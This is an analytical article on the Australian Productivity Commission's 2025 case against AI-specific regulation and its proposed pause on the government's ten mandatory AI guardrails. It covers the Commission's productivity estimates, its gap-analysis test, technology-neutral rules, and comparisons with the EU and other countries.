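# The Australian Productivity Commission's 2025 case against AI-specific regulation

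## What did the Commission recommend, and what was it responding to?

In *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), Australia's Productivity Commission advised the federal government to pause its plan for "mandatory guardrails", a set of ten legal duties for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk artificial intelligence (AI). The Commission wanted the government first to check, area by area, whether existing law covers the harms AI can cause, and to fix that law where it falls short. It recommended AI-specific rules only as a last resort.

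The Commission is the government's independent research and advisory body on economic, social and environmental policy. An Act of Parliament underpins its independence. It works largely in public, inviting submissions and publishing a draft for comment before it finalises its report. It cannot make rules, and ministers can ignore its advice. The August 2025 document was an interim report, so its recommendations were drafts, open for comment until 15 September.

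### Who asked for the advice

The inquiry grew out of a worry about economic growth. Labour productivity (output per hour worked) had grown more slowly in the decade to 2020 than at any time in 60 years. On 13 December 2024 the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, ordered five inquiries into how to raise it. The Treasury's *New PC inquiries on the five pillars of productivity* (2024) listed their subjects as a more dynamic economy, a skilled workforce, data and digital technology, care services, and cheaper, cleaner energy. In the terms of reference, the government asked for "actionable" reforms, with measured benefits where possible. The commissioners therefore had to look for changes that would raise output, and AI safety was one of the constraints on those changes.

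In a letter to the Commission's chair dated 4 February, Chalmers (2025) also asked that all five inquiries look for ways to "streamline regulations and remove unnecessary duplication". Duplication later became one of the Commission's main complaints about the guardrails. But Chalmers credited good regulation with establishing confidence in data and digital technology, so the letter was hardly an order to deregulate.

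The Commission's chair was Danielle Wood, an economist who had run the Grattan Institute, a public policy think tank. She began a five-year term on 13 November 2023, according to her official Productivity Commission profile, *Danielle Wood*. Wood spoke for the five inquiries as a group. When the Commission announced its 15 areas for reform in May 2025, she called higher productivity "the only sustainable way to improve Australians' living standards" in the Commission's *PC opens consultation on reform areas for productivity inquiries* (2025). Two other commissioners, Stephen King and Julie Abramson, ran the digital inquiry. King is also a part-time professor of economics at Monash University.

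One of the four chapters in the Productivity Commission's interim report covers AI; the others cover access to data, privacy law and digital financial reporting. Government can influence AI in other ways, including through training, internet infrastructure and its own purchases, but the Commission said it concentrated on regulation because businesses wanted certainty, countries disagreed about the right approach, other inquiries were already covering skills, and there were "concerning proposals for the regulation of AI in Australia". The guardrails were the main proposal it had in mind.

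### The guardrails

Those proposals came from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. After a public consultation in 2023, the government concluded in January 2024 that voluntary commitments from companies would not be enough to prevent harm, and it appointed a temporary expert group to advise on compulsory ones. The department's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), dated August, described ten practices that any organisation could choose to adopt, and presented them as a guide to what future legislation might look like. The department published the standard on 5 September, the same day it opened consultation on a compulsory version.

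That version appears in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). It would bind developers, who build or adapt AI systems, and deployers, who use them to provide a product or service. For high-risk AI, both would have to:

1. publish an accountability process, with a strategy for complying with the rules
2. run a process to identify and reduce risks
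3. protect their systems and manage the quality and origin of their data
4. test models before release and monitor them afterwards
5. keep a human able to oversee the system and intervene
6. tell people when AI makes decisions about them, talks to them or generates what they see
7. give affected people a way to challenge the outcome
8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain
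9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance
10. carry out a conformity assessment and certify that they comply.

The first nine mandatory guardrails closely match those in the voluntary standard. The tenth would require companies to certify that they comply, in place of the voluntary guardrail on consulting the people their systems affect. A company would need the certificate before putting a high-risk system on the market and would have to renew it periodically. The department had not decided whether the developer, an outside assessor or a regulator should check compliance.

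Much of this is ordinary risk management, but some of the detailed duties are stricter. Developers of general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude) would have to attack their own models in tests to find dangerous capabilities. Anyone training a large, state-of-the-art model that might develop such capabilities would have to disclose the training run to the government.

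The effect of the proposal depends on which systems count as high-risk. For systems with a known or foreseeable use, the department proposed that organisations consider the possible damage to people's rights, health, safety and legal position, to groups, and to the wider economy, society and environment, and how severe and widespread that damage could be. Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would count as high-risk, while software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not.

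This method does not suit general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. The department therefore wanted to treat the models themselves as high-risk, but it is unclear how many models it meant. In one passage it confined the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models, and in another it proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. In its consultation questions it asked whether all of them should be covered, and whether a technical threshold such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOPS would be suitable. (Those figures count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A footnote in the Commission's report wrongly explains them as calculations per second, which is a measure of a computer's speed.) The Commission later summarised the plan as one to classify models above some unspecified threshold as high-risk by default. That summary is milder than the department's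 plainest statement of its proposal, which had no threshold and would have given the Commission more to object to.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources accepted that privacy, consumer, discrimination and sector-specific laws already bind businesses that use AI. But many of those laws impose duties on the business that uses a system and not on the company that built it. They also tend to apply after harm has occurred, and their duties and penalties vary by sector. The department thought AI could spread harm too quickly for lawsuits to keep up with, so it wanted duties that apply before a product reaches the market, as Australia already has for medicines and medical devices.

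It offered three options for turning the guardrails into law, without choosing among them. The government could add them one at a time to existing regimes, each with its own regulator. It could pass framework legislation with common definitions and duties, which would take effect only as Parliament amended other Acts to refer to them. Or it could pass a single AI Act, with an independent regulator to enforce it wherever existing regulators left gaps. The model for the AI Act was a Canadian bill that exempted areas with adequate rules of their own. Similarly, an Australian sector law that met or exceeded the Act's standard could take precedence over it, and the Act could exclude AI medical devices altogether.

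### The Commission's first answer

Consultation closed on 4 October 2024. By 17 October the government had published 275 submissions, according to *Taking responsibility*, a law firm's briefing (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). The Commission's own response, written ten months before the interim report, already contained most of the later argument.

In *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the Productivity Commission asked the department to judge AI against what would happen without it. The right comparison for a self-driving car is a competent, licensed human driver, since a world without road deaths is not a realistic alternative. The right comparison for a diagnostic tool is a health practitioner working without one. The Commission proposed that government first ask whether existing regulation deals with the risk. If it does not, government should clarify or amend that regulation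 and give regulators the money and training to enforce it. Government should introduce new regulation only as a last resort, and only when its benefits exceed its costs.

In its submission, the Commission distinguished AI-specific regulation, which applies because someone uses AI, from technology-neutral regulation, which applies to a harm regardless of the tool that causes it. For example, a duty to certify every AI system that screens job applicants is AI-specific, while a ban on sharing sexual images without consent, whether real or synthetic, is technology-neutral. The Commission also preferred outcomes-based regulation, which sets the result and lets firms choose the procedure, whereas most of the guardrails prescribe the procedure.

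On these grounds the Productivity Commission rejected a new AI Act. It argued that courts would have to work out what one statute meant in fields as different as competition, health care and corporate law, and that the overlap with existing regulators would add to everyone's burden. It was willing to accept either of the other two options. The department had worried that some regulators would neglect AI for lack of money or skill, but the Commission replied that governments control both. It said that rules for general-purpose models based on guesses about future uses would be either ineffective or too broad, so it was better to "wait and see how the technology develops" and deal with real risks as they emerged. It also said Australia should usually be a "regulation-taker", mostly adopting rules made elsewhere, because it imports the technology and sells into larger foreign markets.

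The 2025 report kept nearly all of this: existing law first, technology neutrality, comparison with the status quo, and a preference for following other countries. The last point was always open to dispute, because the department had drawn its guardrails from the European Union's AI Act and the Canadian bill in order to match other countries. By August 2025 the Commission's argument was stronger, because the Canadian bill had stalled and the Commission could describe AI-specific law as rare.

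In 2025, the Commission asked the government for the first time to pause work on all three ways of making the guardrails compulsory until the reviews of existing law were complete. It had accepted two of the three in October 2024, and its submission that month contained neither a call for a pause nor the phrase "last resort". One possible reason for the change is that the health department and the medicines regulator had finished their reviews, and both thought that modest amendments might be enough.

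### The three draft recommendations

In draft recommendation 1.1, the Productivity Commission says the government should "continue, complete, publish and act on" the gap analyses already under way as soon as possible, and begin any missing ones immediately. Each of these reviews should consider how people use AI, how much risk a use adds compared with the status quo, and whether existing frameworks cover that added risk, perhaps with better guidance and enforcement. If they do not, the review should consider how to change them. The Commission also says any regulatory response to harm from AI must be "proportionate, risk-based, outcomes-based and technology-neutral where possible".

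Draft recommendation 1.2 sets the test for AI-specific regulation. The government should consider it only for uses of AI that meet two conditions:

- existing regulatory frameworks "cannot be sufficiently adapted to handle the issue"
- technology-neutral regulations "are not feasible".

Both conditions must hold, which makes the test stricter than it may look. Even if no existing Act can be extended to fill a gap in the law, an AI-specific rule fails the test if Parliament could deal with the harm through a new law that applies whatever tool caused it. The test also considers one use of AI at a time, so it has no obvious place for a duty that attaches to a model before anyone has put the model to a particular use. The department wanted that kind of duty for general-purpose AI.

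Draft recommendation 1.3 applies the same test to the guardrails, which it says the government should impose only where they address harms that existing frameworks cannot mitigate and where new technology-neutral regulation is not possible. It also calls for the government to pause all steps to make the guardrails mandatory until the reviews are complete. The Commission did not make clear when the pause would end. The recommendation refers to completing the reviews, but a heading in the same chapter reads "complete and implemented", which could mean waiting for Parliament to amend several Acts. The Commission urged speed but set no deadline, so the length of the pause would depend on many separate agencies, some of which might not have started their reviews.

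The Productivity Commission acknowledged that AI poses risks and repeated the International AI Safety Report's list of dangers, including biological and chemical attacks, biased decisions and loss of control over AI systems. It argued that few of these risks are wholly new, but accepted that AI can make old ones much worse by making harmful acts, such as creating deepfakes and manipulating public opinion, cheaper and easier to carry out at scale. It also accepted that protecting consumers adequately will inevitably mean losing some innovation.

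The Commission called the guardrails "reasonable risk-management practices for many organisations" and thought them especially useful to small businesses with no procedures of their own. But it objected to making them compulsory, because the duties would cover every high-risk use, including those that an outcomes-based rule could handle better, and might also cover most commercial chatbots. The Productivity Commission's announcement put the likely gain from AI at more than $116 billion over a decade. In it, King warned that economy-wide rules aimed at AI "could see Australia fall behind the curve".

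The Commission advised the government to announce a strong preference for technology-neutral rules within existing frameworks, while saying openly that it kept AI-specific rules in reserve. The Commission reasoned that this would make businesses worry less about a costly new regime without limiting Parliament's options. It also sorted high-risk uses into three groups: those that existing law can control, those that need a new technology-neutral law, and those that need technology-specific rules. It gave privacy as an example of the first group and sexual deepfakes as an example of the second. It gave no example of the third, leaving those uses to be identified in the reviews.

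## Why did the Commission expect AI-specific rules to cost too much?

The Commission expected AI to add greatly to Australia's output, and it thought rules aimed at AI would shrink or delay that gain. It argued that firms would have to prove the same things twice and would put off investing while the law was unsettled, and it cited Europe's privacy law as evidence of how costly burdensome rules can be. It also saw little point in a country that imports most of its AI writing unusual rules of its own. The Commission estimated what AI might be worth but not what the guardrails would cost, so its case relies more on these arguments than on numbers.

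### How the Commission reached $116 billion

The Productivity Commission began with seven studies of how much AI might raise multifactor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The studies implied gains of 0.5% to 13% over ten years. The economist Daron Acemoglu produced the lowest estimate, 0.53%, in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel produced the highest, 8% to 13%, by comparing AI with earlier technological revolutions. When they instead counted the tasks that AI could affect, they got 6.8%, with a range of 0.7% to 12.4%.

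The Commission used Acemoglu's method but changed two of his inputs. The method multiplies the share of economic activity that AI affects by the productivity gain in that activity.

| Step | Acemoglu | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could help with | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 70% |
| Share of economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in that activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
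| Gain across the whole economy | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Acemoglu's 23% figure came from a study of computer vision that used 2022 prices and assumed each firm would build its own system. The Commission assumed that half of all adoption would involve firms building their own systems, and that falling computing costs would make these cost-effective for 50% of tasks. It assumed the other half would use ready-made products, which it expected to be cost-effective for 90% of tasks, giving an average of 70%.

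The Commission's other change was to assume that half of all AI uses would save capital as well as labour. If eight programmers can do the work of ten, for example, the firm also needs fewer laptops and less office space. Acemoglu and the Commission both assumed that AI cuts the labour needed for a task by 21.5%. Acemoglu multiplied this by labour's share of income, because he assumed that AI saves only labour. The Commission counted the full 21.5% for the uses that also save capital and 11.4% for the rest, which gives an average of 16.4%.

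The Commission divided 2.3% by 0.53, labour's share of Australian income, to get a rise of about 4.3% in labour productivity. Dividing by labour's share is Acemoglu's rough way of allowing for the extra capital that firms install as they become more productive. With GDP at $2.67 trillion, the rise is worth about $116 billion, or $4,300 per person.

The Commission's figure of $116 billion "over the next decade" is calculated as the increase in a single year's output once the gains have arrived, not as a ten-year total. If the gains built up evenly, the total over the decade would be around $600 billion.

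### How reliable is the estimate?

Sceptics can point out that the Commission's estimate depends heavily on one assumption, the share of tasks where using AI is profitable. Raising that share from 23% to 70% is enough to lift Acemoglu's estimate from 0.53% to 1.6%, and adding the capital savings makes up the rest of the difference. In both steps the Commission split the economy's uses of AI in half, and neither split is based on data.

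Misch and colleagues' low estimate for the European Union, 1.1% over five years, is not conclusive because it uses the same 23%. The Productivity Commission had a reasonable argument against that number. A premium chatbot subscription costs around $40 a month, while a 1% rise in the average Australian worker's productivity is worth about $150 a month, so even a small improvement would cover the subscription. The Commission also noted that most of the evidence on individual tasks came from earlier, weaker models.

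A harder objection to answer is that gains on individual tasks may not add up to gains for the economy. The Commission accepted that firms may be slow to adopt AI, that weak competition may limit the benefits, and that displaced workers may move into less productive industries. It also listed effects that could raise the gains, such as new products and faster scientific research. So 2.3% is a plausible cautious guess, but calling it a minimum is too strong.

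In its final report, dated 10 December 2025, the Productivity Commission added a low-end scenario. A 0.5% gain in multifactor productivity, close to Acemoglu's figure, would be worth about $26 billion. That is less than a quarter of the headline estimate, but still substantial.

None of these figures is an estimate of what the guardrails would cost. The Commission said it had "not been able to directly estimate" the effects of its AI reforms. In a diagram of its estimates, it listed $13 billion from better use of data as a direct benefit of reform, but put the $116 billion in a separate row called "policy footprint". The $116 billion is therefore an estimate of AI's benefit, and a pause could save any fraction of it. If the guardrails prevented 1% of the benefit, the loss would be about $1.2 billion a year on the main estimate and $260 million in the low case. The Commission never suggested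 what the percentage might be. It also didn't put a value on the harm the guardrails might prevent, which a full comparison would need.

The Commission did estimate the cost of complying with privacy law. Using an international survey of firms' privacy spending, it calculated that about 10,000 larger Australian businesses spend around $2 billion a year. It divided the survey's costs by five because the firms surveyed were unusually active on privacy, and it admitted that the choice of five was "somewhat arbitrary". An equally rough estimate for the guardrails would have been useful, though harder to produce because so much of the proposal was still undecided.

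### Proving the same thing twice

The Commission's best example of duplication came from medical devices. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates them, compared the ten proposed guardrails with its own rules and found close parallels for all of them. The Commission concluded that a company legally selling an AI-based device in Australia was probably already meeting the guardrails' aims. If the guardrails became law, the company would have to demonstrate compliance under both regimes without making patients any safer. Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks, likewise argued that many financial rules already apply when a bank uses AI.

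But medical devices are an unusually favourable case, because they already face checks before they go on sale. The department wanted to extend such checks to other kinds of AI. A finding that the TGA's rules match the guardrails is therefore weak evidence about the rules for software that screens job applicants. The department had also foreseen the double burden, and the exemptions it considered for its AI Act would have removed it. The TGA's finding supports exemptions more strongly than it supports having no guardrails.

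The Commission also observed that many large organisations, including Microsoft, Telstra and the Commonwealth Bank, already manage risk in ways that resemble the guardrails. Making the guardrails mandatory would achieve less at these firms, but it would also cost them less, since they would mainly be paying for records, assessments and certificates. Smaller firms without such procedures would have more to do.

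Some critics denied that the duties duplicated existing law. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society argued that AI systems are so complex and opaque that existing laws are very hard to apply to them without overarching legislation. On that view, a duty to test a system and keep records helps courts and regulators enforce those laws. The Productivity Commission replied that this was not true of all laws, and that only a review of each area could show where the guardrails would add something.

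### Waiting for the rules

The Commission also argued that the mere prospect of regulation can hold back investment, because a firm may not buy or build a system that a future law could make unprofitable. It cited three responses to its inquiry.

The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, said unfinished legislation was causing a "wait-and-see" effect and a "dampening effect on investment". It wanted government to rely on existing frameworks and confine any new law to high-risk uses. Its position was the closest of the three to the Commission's, but it still described the kind of law it would accept, one based on principles and developed with industry.

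MYOB, an accounting software company, mainly wanted to know the status of the guardrails, the likely timetable, the definition of high-risk settings, and which company in a supply chain would bear the legal risk. Montu, a health company, worried about "regulatory overreach", but it also said that an absence of clear regulation "creates risks of its own" and blamed hesitancy on unclear guidelines and liability.

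Either dropping the guardrails or finishing them would resolve some of these complaints. A well-drafted Act could settle MYOB's questions about definitions and supply chains, while a pause without an end date leaves them open. The Commission replied that a new law also creates uncertainty until courts have interpreted it. That is true of most laws in their first few years, and it has to be weighed against the uncertainty of having no decision.

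The responses also came from companies with an interest in the outcome, and the Commission found no investment data to support them. In August it said it was difficult to know how far such concerns had reduced investment. By December it thought Australian businesses were adopting AI more slowly than their peers overseas, but it was unsure how much of this was due to policy. Australia's generally low business investment may be part of the explanation. In early 2025, 82% of firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI, compared with 33% of firms with fewer than five. All of these firms faced the same uncertainty about the guardrails, so something else must explain much of the gap between them.

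### What Europe's privacy law shows

For evidence that regulation has actually damaged innovation, the Commission turned to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Productivity Commission collected several findings:

- Firms with at least 5,000 employees spent more than US$3 million on average to make the transition, in a survey of firms active on privacy.
- European firms cut their data storage by 26% relative to American firms.
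- Venture investment in European technology companies fell by 24% relative to the United States.
- The number of new apps entering the global market halved.

Other studies found lower profits at data-intensive firms and a shift from radical innovations to incremental ones. Smaller firms bore proportionally higher costs.

The Commission acknowledged that this research has limits. Most of the studies cover only the GDPR's first few years, and firms may have adapted since. Changes in market concentration may explain some of the effects, though not the overall result. But many American firms also had to comply with the GDPR, so comparing Europe with the United States may understate the damage.

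Even if the findings are accurate, they do not support the Commission's central distinction between AI-specific and technology-neutral law. The GDPR is largely technology-neutral, the kind of law the Commission prefers, because it applies to personal data whether a firm handles it with an AI model or a spreadsheet. Its costs are evidence that a broad and demanding law can be expensive, but not that an AI-specific law would cost more than a neutral one. A new technology-neutral law could do the same damage if Parliament drafted it badly.

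The evidence is more relevant to the Commission's other preference, for rules that set outcomes instead of procedures. The Commission used the same figures to argue for outcomes-based privacy law, and most of the guardrails prescribe procedures. But the studies measure the effect of the GDPR as a whole and cannot separate out the effect of its procedural duties. They also leave out any privacy gains for Europeans. The GDPR applies to almost every business that holds personal data, whereas the guardrails would cover a smaller, though badly defined, set of AI systems.

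### Following other countries

The Commission wanted Australia to be a "regulation taker" partly because of cost, too. If an Australian rule differed from those of other countries, companies that import or export AI would have to meet an extra set of requirements for the sake of a small market.

The difficulty is deciding whose rules to take. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission described AI-specific regulation as "relatively rare globally". By December it had checked all 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and counted several American states separately. The Productivity Commission sorted them by their share of the group's GDP:

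- 49% had passed no AI-specific law. This group included Australia, Britain, Canada and most American states.
- 16% had passed a narrow one. These were Japan, California, Texas and Utah.
- 35% had passed a broad one. These were the OECD's EU members, South Korea and Colorado.

Countries that make up slightly more than half of the OECD's economy had an AI-specific law of some kind. The Commission dropped the word "rare" from its heading and wrote "No consensus approach" instead. This description is fairer, but it weakens the Commission's argument, because if the world is evenly divided, a country that wants to follow others could join either side.

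GDP is also an odd way to weigh the examples, because the Commission's reasoning is about where Australia's AI comes from and where Australian companies sell. Many leading developers are based in California, so on that basis it matters far more than its share of GDP suggests. California's 2025 law deals mainly with transparency and catastrophic risks. The count also leaves out China, which is not an OECD member.

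Later events have supported the Commission's argument. The EU's duties for high-risk AI, the closest foreign equivalent of the guardrails, were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. EU members account for about 31 of the 35 percentage points in the broad group, so most of that group has passed a law whose main high-risk duties do not yet apply. If Australia had legislated quickly to match Europe, its duties could have taken effect before Europe's. But the EU has not abandoned AI-specific law, since the same amendment banned AI apps that produce fake nude images. Australia had handled that harm with a technology-neutral offence.

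### What Wood said

Wood publicly supported the Commission's position, although much of what she said about regulation was about other topics. In July 2025, before a government summit on economic reform, she called for a "growth mindset". Michael West Media's *Workers could be $14,000 ahead under a growth mindset* (2025) reported that this included ensuring that unnecessary regulation did not undermine AI adoption.

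Wood spoke at the National Press Club on 18 August, the day before the summit. Capital Brief's preview, *Productivity Commission chair warns 'growth' has fallen off government priority lists*, said she would push for "light-touch" regulation of AI and technology (the outlet's phrase, not a quotation from her). Her complaint that day about "regulatory hairballs", reported in Michael West Media's *Red tape ‘hairballs’ to be coughed up onto roundtable* (2025), was about red tape across the economy.

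Wood was more specific about copyright. In Information Age's *Copyright reform could power local AI industry*, she said that current law "creates uncertainty for people who might want to build models in Australia", because it was unclear what they could use and the cost of getting permission could be very high. This obstacle for AI developers comes from an old law that applies to copying by any means, so relying on existing law does not always give businesses certainty. The article also reported, under the heading "No need for AI-specific laws", that she had restated the Commission's stance on AI rules. The heading is blunter than the Commission's recommendation, which kept such laws as a last resort.

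By 2026 the comparison with Europe had become explicit. Walker's list of topics for *What Transformative AI Could Mean for Australia*, a podcast interview with Wood, included why Australia should not follow the EU in passing an AI Act.

Wood's September 2026 article in Climate Control News, *Red tape warning*, is about regulation in general. She cited a survey in which company boards spent 55% of their time on compliance in 2025, up from 24% ten years earlier. She also wrote that businesses had raised regulatory burden more than any other issue during the 2025 inquiries. Neither point can be evidence about the cost of an AI-specific law, since Australia had not passed one. Her main example of a technology held back by cautious regulators was prefabricated housing, which must meet a construction code designed for building on site. She mentioned AI only as a tool that could help regulators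 work faster.

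## How would gap analysis and technology neutrality work?

The Productivity Commission based its alternative to AI-specific rules on the view that few of AI's risks are wholly new. Employers discriminated against job applicants long before they used software to rank them, and computing used a lot of electricity before chatbots existed. The Commission therefore wanted policymakers to concentrate on the additional risk that AI creates.

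This stops governments from blaming AI for old problems, but additional risk is hard to measure. To judge whether hiring software makes discrimination worse, a reviewer needs to know how human recruiters treat the same applicants, and there may be no record of that. Averages can also mislead, because an applicant rejected by one biased recruiter can try the next firm, but if every firm buys the same software, the same flaw may shut that person out everywhere.

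### The test, step by step

Together, the Commission's gap analyses and its limits on AI-specific regulation give a test with five steps:

1. Find out how people use AI, or soon will, and whether that use makes serious harm more likely.
2. Work out who can influence the risk, and whether existing law already covers it.
3. If the law falls short, clarify it, amend it or help the regulator to enforce it.
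4. If that is not enough, consider a new technology-neutral law.
5. Consider an AI-specific law only if a neutral one is not feasible or would not reduce the risk enough.

In the hiring software example, discrimination law already applies to an employer who rejects people because of their sex or age, whatever tool the employer uses. But the Commission also told reviewers to consider whether the nature of AI could hinder enforcement. It might in this case, because a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision. The government could respond with guidance for employers or more money for the regulator. If that failed, Parliament could require employers to explain rejections on request. This rule would be technology-neutral because it would also apply to human recruiters. The government would consider a duty to test or certify the software only if this rule failed too.

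People can disagree about whether existing law is good enough. Australian workplace agreements and awards require employers to consult staff about major changes likely to affect them significantly. Unions told the Productivity Commission that these clauses are inadequate for AI, while employer groups disagreed. The Commission noted the debate but did not settle it. The answer depends partly on how much say workers ought to have, which a legal review cannot determine.

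The amount of work is another problem, because the Commission expected the reviews to cover most areas of civil and criminal law. In *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025), writing for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, called a comprehensive review "Herculean" and unnecessary. They proposed a quicker review of the areas of greatest risk, such as consumer, discrimination and employment law. Sheard, Suzor and colleagues, in *Submission to Productivity Commission Pillar 3*, complained that the Commission had disregarded gaps that regulators and law reform bodies had already found. If they are right, the government could start amending some laws without another review.

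The fifth step is looser than it was in August 2025, when a feasible neutral rule would have blocked an AI-specific one even if the neutral rule was weak. In December the Productivity Commission also allowed AI-specific regulation where neutral rules "cannot adequately mitigate the risk of harm". This concession matters because Parliament can nearly always write a neutral rule, but whether it would work is less certain.

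### Three classes of high-risk use

The interim report divides high-risk uses of AI into those that need only existing law, those that need a new technology-neutral law and those that need technology-specific rules. The Productivity Commission objected that the guardrails would not distinguish between these three classes.

But this argument is partly true by definition, because the Commission defined two of the classes as uses that other rules can adequately control, and such uses do not need the guardrails. It did not estimate how many uses belong in each class. If the reviews found that most high-risk uses needed technology-specific rules, the guardrails would have been fairly well targeted.

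The department had instead sorted uses by how much damage they could do. A government can use severity to decide where precautions matter most and the state of existing law to decide which ones to add. The department's proposal to exempt areas that already had adequate rules was a rough attempt to use both.

### Deepfakes and manufacturers

The Productivity Commission's model of a good technology-neutral law is the Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024. After AI made fake sexual images easy to produce and they spread online, Parliament made it an offence to share sexual images or videos, real or fake, without consent. The Commission also called the law outcomes-based, because the offence depends on sharing the images, not on how the software works.

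A technology-neutral law suits the sharing of fake nude images unusually well, because someone chooses to share the image and the act is wrong whatever tool produced it. But the offence applies to the person who shares the image and puts no duty on the company whose app made it. The EU's ban on apps that produce such images applies to the product itself.

The reviews of consumer law and therapeutic goods law found that some legal terms fit AI badly. Many product safety duties fall on the manufacturer, which can be hard to identify when one company trains an AI model, another adapts it and a third sells the finished product. According to the Productivity Commission, Treasury's review of the Australian Consumer Law found that the definition of "manufacturer" may need amending to clarify what each business in the supply chain must do. The TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of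 Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raised the same doubt about "manufacturer" and about "sponsor", the term for the company legally responsible for supplying a product in Australia.

The medicines regulator otherwise thought its legislation was largely appropriate for AI. It received 53 responses to its consultation, from consumer representatives, health professionals, government bodies and device companies. According to the TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, most respondents agreed but also saw room for amendments and better guidance.

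A definition can decide whether a law applies at all, as with digital scribes, which use AI to write up a doctor's notes. The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny* reported that the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) wanted to examine whether scribes are medical devices and, if so, whether they comply with the rules. *TGA publishes consultation findings* (Gordon, Wolbers and colleagues, 2025) added that the regulator had recommended an urgent review of digital mental health tools. So a framework can be sound for the products it covers while companies argue that it doesn't cover theirs.

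The Productivity Commission recommended the therapeutic goods review as a template, although many of that review's findings called for more review and consultation. In December the Commission listed details that future reviews could add, including which AI harms each change would address, what kinds of change to consider and who should do any further work. Without these details, an agency could complete its gap analysis but give Parliament little to enact.

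### Four kinds of gap

The Commission's final report added a guide to the gaps that agencies might find and how to respond to them.

| Gap | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates a new harm or makes a rare one common | Sexual deepfakes | Pass a neutral law; consider a technology-specific one if that is not feasible or adequate |
| A law covers the harm but may not apply to AI | Unclear definition of "manufacturer" | Amend the law to make clear that it applies |
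| A law applies, but AI makes the harm much more likely | Fraud, breaches of privacy | Enforce the law better or raise penalties; consider a technology-specific law if that is not enough |
| A law covers the harm, but AI makes liability harder to establish | Harm from a system whose workings nobody can explain | Find the best solution for each area of law |

For cases where AI makes an already illegal act more common, the Commission went straight from better enforcement to technology-specific law, skipping the usual step of trying a new technology-neutral law first. This makes sense because a neutral law already bans the act, and a second one might add little. It also means AI-specific rules could be fewer steps away for fraud than the phrase "last resort" suggests.

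Amending a law to clarify that it covers AI also blurs the Commission's main distinction. A consumer law that mentions AI developers in its definition of "manufacturer" is still a general law, but a few of its words apply only to AI. The Commission evidently had no objection to this, and mainly opposed a separate set of duties for AI across the economy.

The interim report used copyright as a case study. The Productivity Commission thought adapting copyright law could solve the problems AI posed, as it mostly had with earlier copying technologies. It sought views on an exception that would let developers train models on protected works without permission. By December, the Commission considered any change premature. It recommended monitoring licensing markets, artists' incomes and overseas court decisions for three years, with an independent review possible after that. A gap analysis can therefore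 find a problem without leading to a change in the law.

### Why prefer neutral rules?

The Productivity Commission gave three reasons for making rules technology-neutral. Neutral rules stay relevant when technology changes. They avoid loopholes, because a rule about AI doesn't apply when someone causes the same harm by other means. For example, if the law banned only discriminatory software, an employer could go back to discriminating without it. Neutral rules also don't discourage people from using a new tool that may be no more harmful than the old one.

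Australia's Robodebt scandal supports the point about loopholes. The government used an automated system to issue debt notices to welfare recipients. It expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, but Davis and colleagues put the eventual payouts to the people affected at $2.4 billion. They noted that the system was a relatively crude algorithm, not AI. A law on automated decisions would therefore have covered it, but an AI-specific law might not have.

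Davis and colleagues agreed that technology-neutral legislation should be the default, even though they also wanted a law on high-risk AI. They warned that neutral rules work only if regulators interpret them consistently, give guidance early and have enough money. Otherwise firms have to guess how existing laws apply to new AI systems.

### Are AI models like cars?

The Productivity Commission accepted that technology-neutral rules are not always enough, and gave the example of motor vehicles. A vehicle model must meet the Australian Design Rules before anyone can import it. The Commission said the government had judged that neutral approaches could not adequately address the harm from design defects and malfunctions.

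Advanced AI models resemble cars in several ways. Every copy of a model has the same design flaws. Most users cannot inspect the product well enough to protect themselves, and punishing a careless user does not fix a defect. Australia also imports most of its AI, so a condition that developers must meet before entering the market could be more practical than enforcing rules against them afterwards. The department reasoned similarly when it compared the guardrails with the rules for medicines.

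AI also differs from cars in important ways. Cars are a fairly narrow category, while AI includes avocado-sorting robots as well as chatbots, so a comparable rule would have to specify a particular class of models. AI can also enter the country over the internet, which makes an import rule harder to enforce. Nobody can test everything an advanced model might do as reliably as engineers can test brakes.

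Gradient Institute's *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025) expanded on this last difference. The institute, an Australian non-profit research group, argued that the Commission's principles would suit a new form of transport with fixed capabilities, well-understood workings and risks that depend on how people use it. It said advanced AI is different because its capabilities change unpredictably, it has many unforeseen uses, and even its developers understand little about its internal workings.

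The car comparison therefore shows why a product might need its own rules, but not that anyone can yet write good ones for AI. The Gradient Institute wanted a national body to research, monitor and measure AI's capabilities and risks so that later rules would have a scientific basis. It did not ask for broad mandatory rules straight away.

### Models with too many uses to review

The Gradient Institute also doubted that agencies could manage general-purpose models by reviewing one use at a time, because new uses would emerge after the review ended.

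The Productivity Commission expected agencies to review their laws regularly. It said the government's new AI Safety Institute would help by monitoring and testing emerging technology and working directly with regulators. Existing laws can also cover uses that nobody foresaw. For instance, consumer law can apply if a bank's chatbot misleads a customer in an unexpected way.

This is a reasonable answer for harms that resemble old ones and appear slowly enough for an agency to respond. It works less well for dangers that no agency is responsible for. The Commission wanted the body with expertise in each use of AI to carry out the review, but no regulator has long experience of people losing control of an AI system, and there is little existing law to check for gaps. The AI Safety Institute could study such a danger, but the Commission described the Institute's job as monitoring, testing and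 sharing information, which does not include making a developer change its product.

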